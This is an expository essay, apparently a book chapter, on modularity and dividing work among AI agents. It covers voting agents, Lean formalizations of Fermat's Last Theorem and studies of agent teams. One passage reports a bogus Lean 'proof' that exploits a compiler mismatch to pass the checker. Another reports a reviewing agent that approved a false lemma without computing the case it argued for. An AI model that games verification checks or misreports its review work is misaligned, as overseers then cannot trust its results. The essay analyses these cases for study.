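If *q* is 0.999, a model without voting has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. With a vote margin of *k* = 3, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. If *q* is 0.99, a margin of three gives a success rate of 34%, and a margin of four raises it to 99%. These figures are too optimistic if copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

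Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with a margin of three. Most moves needed only three votes, though one took 18. The system also discarded answers in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

The margin needed for a given level of reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, *s*, so the total computation grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. A puzzle ten times as long takes a little more than ten times as much computation. Computation rises much faster with *m*, the number of moves each agent has to make before the vote. For a given margin, it is proportional to 1/*q*ᵐ⁻¹, which is about 23,000 when *q* = 0.99 and *m* = 1,000. Tempus has almost the same problem, since he too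 has to get a thousand steps right in a row before he can keep anything.

The designers gave the agents a lot of help in advance. Under the strategy they supplied, an agent moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk, and otherwise makes the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Each step has one right answer, which a few lines of ordinary code could find. The designers also chose what counts as a step, and they knew that an agent needed only the previous move and the current position. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to study how well models carry out a plan, and they leave open the problem of how to find good ways to divide a task automatically. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers. With enough votes, they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those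 with six-digit numbers.

MAKER's agents see very little, but they are strongly coupled. If one passes on a wrong position, every later move starts from that error, as in the lock whose dials depend on their neighbours. The short context makes each answer easy to produce and compare with others, while the vote makes the answer reliable enough for later agents to use. The experiment doesn't measure these two benefits separately, which would also require running agents that make one move at a time but can see the full history.

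### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematicians have a much stronger check than a vote. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can verify every step. A small core program called the kernel does the final checking. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians particularly like being able to work with people they have never met. They can build on a lemma without trusting the person who wrote it.

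Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and it ran to 129 pages. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. A researcher occasionally told them which parts to prioritise.

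The agents' early attempts failed partly because the agents lost track of the project. Another cause was duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build the platform the agents later used. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof. Those lines remained usable after the attempts failed, just as Hora's finished subassemblies stay intact when a phone call interrupts him.

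The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of statements and the links between them. As *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains, an agent that can't prove a statement directly can prove that it follows from several smaller ones, even if nobody has proved those yet. Each smaller statement becomes a task that any agent can take on without downloading or compiling the larger proof. Once agents have proved them all, the platform marks the larger statement as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so the proofs that rely on it stay valid.

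The same paper describes how agents corrected a mistake in a different project, a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. One agent based part of the argument on a smaller statement that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected statement completed that branch of the proof. The agents lost some work, but the mistake couldn't get into the final theorem because Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false statement.

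The second Fermat run, in November 2026, used the thousand agents described earlier, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. Martin reports that they used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. They ran on a newer model and had a considerable head start. All but one of the statements on their list were milestones toward the theorem, and they also had the necessary definitions and a one-sentence sketch of the route. The lemmas carried over from the first run were stable intermediate results that a different team on a different model could use unchanged. An automatic grader checked each new proof.

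The experimenters also faced interruptions like the watchmakers'. When they ran 100 agents on a single machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They therefore gave each of the thousand agents its own machine.

Both teams knew the general route beforehand. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate formalization of the theorem at Imperial College London, identifies the first team's source in his Xena blog post *FLT* (2026) as a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. The agents still had far more to work out than those in the Hanoi experiment. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the first run and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents found the thousands of smaller steps themselves, although they adapted 106 files from earlier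 human projects.

### What a passed check guarantees

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement as written, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements faithfully expressed the original mathematics. They warn that a flawed statement affects every proof that imports it. This was less dangerous for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the final statement is short and a comparison tool confirmed that it matched a reference version. An oddly worded intermediate statement could waste the agents' time, but the result still held if that statement was true and helped prove the goal.

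Anthropic reports that before an agent began work on a statement, other agents usually reviewed it, and that they caught several false ones early. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing for a case without computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

Someone also has to check that the pieces fit together. Prove2Me compiled each proof using only the statements it relied on, so a "proved" mark didn't yet cover the whole tree. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform as a single project and checked them with a second, independently written version of the kernel. They also planned to confirm that no theorem depended on itself through a chain of others, since such a circle would leave every theorem in it unproved.

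Checking software can have faults too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, presents a short, bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. The company had found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Combining the two answers "proves" that an empty piece of text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's kernel was sound. The trick requires an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and this axiom is visible to anyone who asks Lean to list the ones behind the proof. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't depend on this loophole.

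### Checked lemmas or restricted information?

The Fermat runs are good evidence that checked intermediate results make very large jobs possible. They give much less support to the idea that agents should see and exchange little, because agents in the first run could search descriptions of the statements on the platform, see open tasks and review one another's work. In the second run, all thousand agents shared a database and repository.

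The failed attempts suggest that this sharing was necessary. Those attempts also produced Lean code that the final proof could use, so the agents already had a way to make results stable. But they lacked a common view of the project, and they succeeded once they had one.

This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since Prove2Me also introduced separate files for statements and proofs, faster compilation and a search tool. The second run changed the model, the number of agents and the starting material. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their case studies. Six agents on two consumer subscriptions, costing about $400, produced 151,000 lines of Lean from a textbook. An earlier project had used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines. But the newer project had stronger models as well as a better platform, and the two projects used different books. To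 separate the explanations, researchers would have to keep the model, the task and the checker fixed and change only how much of the project each agent can see.

Proofs did stay restricted. An agent that uses a lemma needs only its statement, and the proof can be much longer. One agent in the first run wrote a single proof of 7,300 lines. Restricting proofs is information hiding in Parnas's sense, and it saves computing time as well as context. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one proof forces the computer to recompile every file that depends on it, even if the statement stays the same. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting queue of changes becomes the main bottleneck for large teams of agents.

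Working in isolation also had drawbacks. Agents wrote many small helper lemmas inside their own proof files and often duplicated one another's. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in these files matched a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The proofs also depended on particular versions of Lean and its main library, Mathlib. An upgrade changed 26% of the proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair.

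Agents can safely ignore the inside of a proof, and exchange little about it, only because Lean has checked it. Without that check, an agent using the lemma would have to read all 7,300 lines or risk building on a mistake. A lead agent that receives a two-page summary of a long investigation usually has no comparable check, so it must either look at the underlying material or trust the summary.

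## Improving one part at a time

The third premise is that a system is evolvable if people can improve its parts separately. *Is modularity necessary for evolvability?* (Hansen, 2003) defines evolvability more broadly, as the ability to respond to a selective challenge, which requires being able to produce the right kind of variation. Simon's watchmaker parable doesn't establish the premise, because Hora's subassemblies help him finish watches but don't make the watches better.

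Simon argued in 2002 that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness faster than others, whether their variation comes from mutation or from crossover (the mixing of two parents' genes). This doesn't imply that the best nearly decomposable organism is fitter than the best organism of any other kind.

### When a part has a value of its own

*Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007) points out that natural selection acts on whole organisms, so an organ matters only through what it contributes to the whole. A change to one organ can spread reliably only if it helps in most of the bodies in which it occurs. An engineer who replaces one module and then measures the whole system depends on the same condition.

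Suppose an AI system has a search module, which finds documents, and a writing module, which turns them into answers. Each has an old version (0) and a new version (1), and the new versions use a richer document format that the old ones can't handle. The system scores as follows:

| | Old writer (0) | New writer (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old search (0)** | 2 | 1 |
| **New search (1)** | 1 | 3 |

An engineer who starts with the old versions of both modules and tests one replacement at a time sees the score fall from 2 to 1, whichever module she replaces. She rejects both new modules and stays at 2, although replacing them together would give 3.

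Two teams working at the same time can do even worse. If the system starts with the new search module and the old writer, the search team sees that going back to its old version would raise the score to 2, and the writing team sees that its new version would raise it to 3. If both act at once, they end up with the old search module and the new writer, which again scores 1. Both teams then have a reason to switch back, and they can repeat this cycle forever.

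The four scores fit the formula

$$f(a,b) = 2 - a - b + c\,ab$$

where *a* and *b* are the versions of the two modules and *c* = 3. The number *c* measures how much the value of one replacement depends on the other. If *c* is below 1, each old version is better whatever the other module is, so testing one module at a time finds the best system from any starting point. If *c* is between 1 and 2, the old pair is still the best, but an engineer who starts with the new pair gets stuck there. Above 2, the new pair is the best and the old pair is the trap. Separate improvement therefore works when the interaction is small compared with what each module contributes by itself.

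This interaction is a form of task interdependence, and it differs from the coupling in Simon and Ando's matrix. Two programs that never affect each other's behaviour can have a large *c* if a third program needs both their outputs in the same format. Low coupling between running modules therefore does not guarantee that each can be improved separately.

### Searching by parts

Callebaut reports that Simon, shortly before his death, was very excited about a 1999 simulation by Frenken, Marengo and Valente, in *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation*. This simulation is probably the model behind his claim about speed. It builds on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model, in which a design is a string of *N* elements, each set to 0 or 1. Each element makes a contribution that depends on its own setting and those of *K* others. The model draws these contributions at random,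 and the design's score is their average. The scores of all possible strings form a "fitness landscape", and a local peak is a string that no small change improves.

Frenken and colleagues built a nearly decomposable landscape of strings of 12 elements, grouped into three modules of four. Elements within a module all affected one another, and one element in each module had a one-way link to the next module. There were 180 searchers of six types, with each type dividing the string into blocks of a different size (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 elements). At each step, a searcher changed some elements in one block and kept the change if the total score rose. After every ten steps, the 30 lowest scorers were replaced by copies of the survivors, with the copies starting from new random strings.

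Because the modules were linked, only searchers that could change all 12 elements at once were certain to find the best string eventually. But they had 4,096 strings to choose from, and searchers with blocks of four, which have only 16 settings each, outcompeted them. Even searchers with blocks of three, which cut across the real modules, remained fairly common.

All the searchers in the simulation faced the same landscape and differed only in how they divided it up. The result supports searching by parts when the problem is nearly decomposable. Callebaut describes it as nearly decomposable organisms displacing the others, but the simulation didn't compare nearly decomposable organisms with other organisms.

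### Too many modules or too few

Designers rarely know where the real modules are. Intel divided the design of its Itanium chip among separate teams. When engineers later altered some modules to speed up slow signals, each change could disrupt the work of several hundred other people. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) uses this case to introduce a simulation of what happens when designers misjudge where the modules are.

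Their simulated firms make 30 yes-or-no decisions, which really belong to five nearly independent modules of six. The designers may divide them into anything from one module to 30. In each period, every module picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it if that improves the module's own performance. Scores start at about 0.5, and these are the averages at the end of 100 periods:

| Modules in the design | Average score |
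|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 |
| 5 (the real number) | 0.680 |
| 30 | between 0.565 and 0.575 |

Designs with three or six modules did about as well as the design with five, so small mistakes in the number of modules made little difference. The effect of a large mistake depended on its direction. A firm with a single module tries only one change per period instead of five, but it takes every interaction into account, so the changes it accepts are real improvements. Its score was still rising after 100 periods and had reached 0.685 by period 1,000. A firm with 30 modules tries 30 changes per period, and many of those it accepts damage other modules. Those modules then change in response, and the firm's score rises and falls without making progress.

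The trouble more likely comes from judging each change by the changed module's own performance, ignoring its effect on the rest, than from making changes simultaneously, as the two teams above did. Ethiraj and Levinthal got similar results when only one module changed per period.

They also let firms copy better-performing modules from one another. When firms could improve only by copying, too many modules did less harm than too few, because copying a large module brings in many unsuitable decisions along with good ones. When firms could also make their own changes, too many modules again did more harm than too few. Each surplus module lowered performance by 0.0075 points, and each missing module by 0.0059. The difference per module is modest, but a designer can have as many as 25 modules too many and at most four too few.

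Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure should lean towards integration. Their *Bounded Rationality and the Search for Organizational Architecture* (2004) examines whether managers can discover the real modules, and finds that this depends heavily on whether the underlying problem is hierarchical, meaning that some decisions set constraints for others. This limits trial and error as a way to find good boundaries, because it works best on problems that already have the structure Simon described.

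### Fast improvement and good solutions

Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004), in *The Value and Costs of Modularity*, viewed small modules more favourably. They compared three populations of 100 searchers, which used blocks of one, five or ten elements, on a 40-element problem whose real modules had five elements each. After 10,000 trials, every searcher with blocks of five had found the best solution, and none of the others had. Those with blocks of one were stuck on local peaks, while those with blocks of ten were still improving slowly.

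Early on, however, the searchers with blocks of one were well ahead, because they could test small improvements quickly. When the program replaced the 20 worst searchers with copies of the best every 50 steps, the searchers with blocks of one took over the population before the better method could catch up. An AI company that has to release a new product every few months may face similar pressure to choose quick improvements over a better design.

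The two studies disagree partly because they use different scores to judge a change to a module. In the model of Brusoni and colleagues, a change to one block is accepted only if the whole system's score doesn't fall, so the search can get stuck but can't make the system worse. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, each module's changes are judged only by that module's own score, so in a design with too many modules, changes can keep undoing earlier progress. For someone building a team of agents, this suggests that small components are much less risky when the builder tests every change on the complete task. Each component can still work with a narrow context.

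Brusoni and colleagues also challenge the common belief that modular designs cope better with change. They moved searchers to a new random position at every step, to imitate a constantly changing environment, and compared changing one element with changing many. When a searcher landed in a bad position, changing many elements was more likely to help and helped more, even though the elements were completely independent. This advantage is limited, because changing many elements at random tends to bring a score back towards the average, which is a large gain for a searcher in a very bad position but usually a loss for one already doing well.

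### Conditions under which modular networks evolve

In those simulations the modeller chose the modules. Other studies have examined when modules evolve without being specified in advance. In simulations with a constant goal, networks usually end up non-modular. Even a network that starts out modular quickly gains connections that raise its fitness and blur its modules, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*. Tuning an AI system against one fixed benchmark may blur its modules in the same way.

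Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found in 2005 that modular networks evolve when the goal keeps changing but always combines the same sub-goals. For example, a network might have to recognise one pattern on the left and another on the right, and report sometimes whether both are present and sometimes whether either is. Modules for the two patterns remain useful when the goal changes, and only the connections between them need to change. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a simpler version that can be solved mathematically and suggests how such changes also speed up evolution.

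Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found a second condition for modularity to evolve, which doesn't require a changing goal. They evolved small networks to detect whether an eight-pixel image had an object on both the left and the right. In half the trials, they selected only for performance, and in the other half they also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections.

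After 25,000 generations, the networks with a connection cost scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, compared with 0.18 for the others. They split the left and right inputs into separate modules in 56% of trials, while networks without the cost never did. The typical network with the cost got every answer right, compared with 98% for the typical network without it.

Clune and colleagues then took networks that performed perfectly and changed the task from "both sides" to "either side". Networks that had evolved with a connection cost typically needed 3 generations to adapt, while the others needed 65. The reverse change typically took 12 and 222.5 generations, respectively. This is direct evidence that modular networks can be easier to improve, but the new task used the same two sub-problems as the old one. The connection cost also made networks somewhat more modular on a task that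 required all eight pixels at once, so sparse connections are weak evidence that a task can be divided into separate parts.

Modules don't always appear, and systems can innovate without them. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks in which hosts and parasites kept adapting to each other. The networks produced innovations, but modularity didn't increase under any combination of parameters, even when only half the genes were involved in this coevolution.

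### Hansen's objection

Hansen accepts that modularity is attractive because selection can improve each trait without disturbing the others if traits vary independently. But he objects to its effect on the supply of variation. Many genes are pleiotropic, meaning that they affect several traits. Pavlicev, Cheverud and Hansen explain in *The relationship between pleiotropy and evolvability* that restricting each gene to fewer traits also reduces the traits' genetic variation.

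Suppose an organism has 100 genes and ten traits. If each gene affects one trait, only ten genes can change a typical trait. If every gene affects every trait, all 100 can change each trait, but most changes will have side effects. The most evolvable arrangement may therefore lie between these extremes. A rough parallel in AI is a language model shared by ten components. Improving that model can improve all ten at once, whereas ten separate models would each have to be improved.

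Altenberg argues that the benefits people attribute to modularity come from an alignment between the changes an organism can produce and the changes that selection rewards. Modules make this alignment easier but don't guarantee it. In the document example, an engineer who can replace both the search and writing modules in one step can make the change the system needs. The boundary between the modules is the same as before, but it no longer prevents the improvement.

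Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, question the assumption that modules must be nearly independent in Simon's sense. Modules that are not nearly independent can still be useful if each has few settings worth considering. For example, two modules may have 100 settings each, and the best setting for one may always depend on the setting of the other. If only two settings of each module are ever best, someone who has found them has to test four combinations instead of 10,000.

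A more technical doubt is whether the Simon-Ando theorem applies to evolution. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues asked when a population first settles around local fitness peaks and only later moves between them, much as temperatures even out within rooms before they even out across a building. They found that this happens on a wide range of landscapes if mutations are rare enough, though sometimes for the trivial reason that hardly anything changes. The condition seems difficult to satisfy when there is genetic recombination.

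In Shpak and colleagues' analysis, the parts are genotypes and the groups are clusters of similar genotypes, not organs or modules. A population can therefore satisfy the theorem even if none of its organisms is nearly decomposable. Their work doesn't refute Simon's claim that nearly decomposable organisms improve faster, but it means that the claim doesn't follow from the 1961 theorem alone. The claim has to rest on models of search, whose results depend on how well the chosen modules match the problem.

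### Separate services or joint training

Eric Drexler and Gwern Branwen disagree about what kind of AI will prevail, partly because they differ on whether separate improvements can keep up with improvements to a whole system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler expects advanced AI to grow out of ordinary research and development, in which people build, test and combine systems for bounded tasks while AI automates more and more of the work. The result would be a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones. Together they could do anything a general agent could, without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own.

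In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that systems that act will outcompete systems that only give people information. Agents have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each action. They should also learn better, since a system that learns to choose actions can learn to choose its own data, how long to think, when to consult a database, and even its own design. Gwern is writing about agency, not modularity, but the argument also counts against fixed boundaries between parts, because training can't improve a choice that a designer has settled in advance.

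Drexler answers that developers can use these learning methods inside a service. They can train an agent for a bounded job, with a limited budget and time, and control its inputs and outputs even if they don't understand the network inside. Broader systems can then coordinate narrower ones. Gwern argues that competitors who remove such limits will gain an advantage, and that users will have an incentive to connect tools into systems that act by themselves.

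In terms of the two-module example, Drexler's forecast depends on most interactions between services being small, or on developers noticing when two services have to change together. Gwern's depends on large interactions that training can discover and exploit. Today's agent teams partly fit both forecasts. The subagents are usually copies of one general model whose whole network was trained at once, which favours Gwern's account of where ability comes from. But builders also give those copies separate jobs and can rearrange them without retraining, much as Drexler expected of services.

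### Replacing and tuning components

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the problem of improving learned components separately as "changing anything changes everything". If one input to a predictive model starts to behave differently, retraining may change how the model uses all the other inputs.

Sculley and colleagues also warned about models trained to correct other models. Suppose one model predicts delivery times that are always two minutes too short, and a second model learns to add two minutes. If engineers fix the first model, the combined prediction becomes two minutes too long. They called this an "improvement deadlock", because making one component more accurate makes the system worse.

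Language models can often handle an unfamiliar format without retraining, so this problem is less severe for them than for the models of 2015. It can still occur, because a prompt may contain instructions that compensate for one model's tendencies. But several experiments from 2025 suggest that improving one component at a time often works in compound systems, which combine several model calls or tools.

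*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies which language model to use for each module of a system. Its method, LLMSelector, takes one module at a time and gives it the model that performs best there, until no replacement helps. The method relies on the paper's finding that the whole system often does better when one module improves and the others stay the same. With models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it raised accuracy by 5% to 70% compared with using the same model for every module. The systems tested included simple ones in which models debate an answer or revise their own work, so the finding may not carry over to long projects with many dependencies.

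*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the failure that Ethiraj and Levinthal found in firms with too many modules. It gives each component its own score to maximise, but repeatedly measures the whole system's performance and adjusts each score so that it rises when that performance does. Components can then improve separately without working against one another. On five systems, this method beat the strongest alternatives by about 12% on average.

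*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read records of a system's runs and rewrite one module's prompt at a time. It keeps a new prompt only if the system's results improve. It outperformed a method that trains the model's weights on the final results, while using up to 35 times fewer runs. The comparison favours changing one module at a time when few runs are available, but one method changes prompts and the other changes weights, so modularity alone doesn't explain the result.

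The same researchers tried combining modules from different versions of a system, as Ethiraj and Levinthal's firms did. This improved overall results with GPT-4.1 mini but worsened them with Qwen3 8B, a smaller open model. *Multi-module GRPO* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) found that combining prompt tuning with weight training across the modules raised accuracy by about 5% over prompt tuning alone.

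A part is easiest to replace when its interface defines what counts as a good output, as it did for the Lean-checked lemmas that one Fermat team passed to the next. A summary or a plan has no such guarantee, so an engineer who replaces the model that writes it also has to test the agents that read it.

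## Dividing a task among agents with narrow context

The fourth premise is that the tasks people give to AI divide into pieces with few links between them, so a good choice in one piece seldom depends on the choices in the others. The degree of dependence between pieces, called task interdependence, is a property of the work and does not change when a designer rearranges the workers.

Suppose two agents each translate half of a novel and never exchange a message. The agents are uncoupled, since neither can affect what the other does, but the two halves are still linked because the heroine needs the same name and way of speaking in both. Now suppose ten agents each convert a different photograph to another file format while reading everything the others write. They could influence one another heavily, but the task doesn't require them to agree on anything.

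Giving each agent a narrow context weakens the connections between agents. The dependencies between parts of the task remain, and the agents have fewer ways to handle them.

### How conflicts add up

Suppose ten agents each do one piece of a task, and none can see the others' work. For each link between two pieces, there is a 2% chance that the two agents make incompatible choices. If conflicts arise independently, the chance that a task with *L* links has no conflicts is 0.98ᴸ.

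When each piece depends only on the one before it, ten pieces have nine links. When every piece depends on every other, they have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. The table gives the chance of finishing without any conflict:

| Pieces | Each depends on the one before | Each depends on all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% (9 links) | 40% (45 links) |
| 20 | 68% (19 links) | 2% (190 links) |

Splitting a task into smaller pieces does little harm if the pieces form a chain, but a great deal if every piece depends on all the others. The agents are equally reliable in every cell of the table.

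A lead agent can remove links by settling some choices in advance. If both translators start with the same list of names, they can't disagree about the heroine's name. But someone has to foresee which choices need settling. If the list doesn't cover a pun in chapter 2 that returns in chapter 19, the two agents will probably translate it differently. Real links also differ in strength. Copies of one model may agree more often than the calculation assumes, because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation.

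### Factored cognition

The idea of giving each worker only part of a problem predates today's agent teams. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, called it factored cognition and tested it on people in the late 2010s. The motive was largely safety. If a machine reasoned in small steps, people might be able to check every step even when nobody could follow the reasoning as a whole.

In one of Ought's experiments, each programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes for a stranger, who took over. In another, judges assessed arguments about film reviews one step at a time, and no judge saw the whole argument. These early trials used small problems and didn't settle whether the method could work on hard ones.

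John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, attacked the idea in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022). He argued that companies already have strong incentives to split hard problems among people who know little about the whole, but find it very difficult. Much of the difficulty is working out what the pieces should be, which requires the understanding that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

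Defenders of factored cognition replied that companies are a poor guide. Employees are expensive, slow to brief and have interests of their own, whereas a machine could run as many copies of a worker as it needed. Much of this reply now holds for agent teams. As Anthropic notes in its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, a developer can copy an agent or give it a new job at will. But copying agents doesn't help anyone find the right way to divide a task. The designers of the million-move Hanoi system chose the pieces themselves, and the agents that found their own pieces in the Fermat project could use a proof checker to test whether each one was sound.

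### Research and coding

In June 2025, two AI companies gave what looked like opposite advice about agent teams. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. A lead agent plans the research and creates subagents that search in parallel. In Anthropic's internal tests, the system did about 90% better than a single agent. Willison, who had been sceptical of such designs, wrote that the account had changed his mind.

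The team and the single agent didn't use the same amount of computation in this comparison. Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On a public test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Some of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens, and dividing the task may have been mainly a convenient way to use them.

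That same month Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In a passage that Floyd quotes in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, Yan wrote that in 2025, running several agents together "only results in fragile systems". He said decisions were too dispersed and agents couldn't share their context thoroughly enough. In a later interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), the host compared the problem to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on.

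Yan's example was a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. If one agent makes the background and another makes the bird, both have to choose a drawing style, a scale and a speed. Agents that can't see each other's work choose differently. As Floyd recounts, giving both agents the full task description didn't solve the problem. The description doesn't include the choices each agent makes along the way. According to the summary in *Cognition / Devin*, Yan therefore recommended that agents share the full record of their work, not just individual messages.

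The companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest, because they were describing different tasks. Agents that write parts of one program constantly make choices that have to match, while subagents that read different web pages seldom do. Anthropic's post warned that tasks with many dependencies between agents were a poor fit for multi-agent systems, and gave most coding as an example.

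By 2026 Cognition and Anthropic were giving even more similar advice. Cognition announced that "a narrower class" of multi-agent systems now worked, in which several agents contribute intelligence but "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent at a time changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists three arrangements that Cognition uses: one agent reviews another's code, a small, fast model consults a larger one on hard questions, and a manager delegates to other agents. Anthropic recommended subagents for subtasks that depend little on each other.

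Cognition's rule keeps the linked choices in one context and divides only the reading and judging. The reviewing agent benefits from having less context. The blog gu-log reports that this agent starts with a clean context and finds about two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. A reviewer that hasn't seen the author's reasoning is probably less likely to accept the author's mistakes. These results are good evidence for narrow context in checking, but they come from a company describing its own product, with no comparison to reviewers given more context.

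### One agent against four kinds of team

Researchers have to give one agent and a team the same amount of computation to separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of doing more of it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) set out to do this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, using the same prompts and tools. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two sets of tasks, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents.

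Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, a lead agent directed the others and combined their findings, as in the design Anthropic recommends as a starting point. In decentralized teams, all the agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had a lead agent but also allowed some messages between the others.

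These are the average success rates for a single agent and for two of the team types:

| Tasks | One agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Web search | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |

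Decentralized teams did best on the office tasks (66%) and on web search (35%). Averaged over all tasks and team types, using a team reduced performance by a relative 0.3%, but this average includes an 81% gain and a 70% loss.

The records of individual runs suggest why the results differed so much. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news about a merger while a second went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one at a time and ran out of turns before it got far with any of them. The three inquiries hardly depended on each other until the lead agent combined them.

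The Minecraft tasks, from the PlanCraft test, required a sequence of steps, each of which depended on the state left by the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall, which took three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were pointless, since looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team used its budget on messages that the task barely needed.

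The result is partly due to bad division, since a sensible lead would have seen that the wall was a job for one agent. The comparison tested a design that always divides the work, and its outcome is a reason to let the lead decide whether to delegate.

It is also hard to predict which tasks will behave like the financial ones. Kim and colleagues scored each set of tasks from 0 to 1 for how sequential and difficult it was. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42, yet financial analysis had the largest gains and PlanCraft the largest losses. They attribute the difference to the financial tasks being decomposable. The records make this plausible, but their score did not reflect it. A builder with a new task would need a measure of interdependence that doesn't require running a team to see whether it fails.

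*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) may be a step towards mapping the dependencies within a task. It represents 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents as networks that record who sent a message, wrote a file or read one, and when. These networks show how the agents interacted, which may differ from how the parts of the task depend on one another, because agents can miss a dependency or send messages they don't need.

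It is unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of steps and that all systems used the same number of reasoning tokens, an average of 4,800 per trial. But they also report that single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralized teams, although both succeeded on about 46% of tasks. The equal token counts and the 3.1-fold difference can't both be right if "tokens" means the same thing in each. If the teams used more tokens, dividing the work was even less efficient than the success rates suggest.

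### How errors grew

Kim and colleagues also estimated how far errors spread. Relative to a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the records, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, so they don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

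The difference in final results was much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, while centralized teams failed on 54%. After the researchers controlled for other properties of the teams, the amplification figure didn't help predict success by itself, but it did in combination with the single agent's success rate. The better a model did alone, the more strongly high amplification was associated with poorer results.

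Independent teams exchanged the least information and did worst overall. This may have been because nobody checked their work, as the final step combined their outputs, including any mistakes. The Hanoi agents didn't communicate with their fellow voters either, but voting removed nearly all of their errors. A fair test of narrow channels would include independent agents whose answers are compared before anyone uses them.

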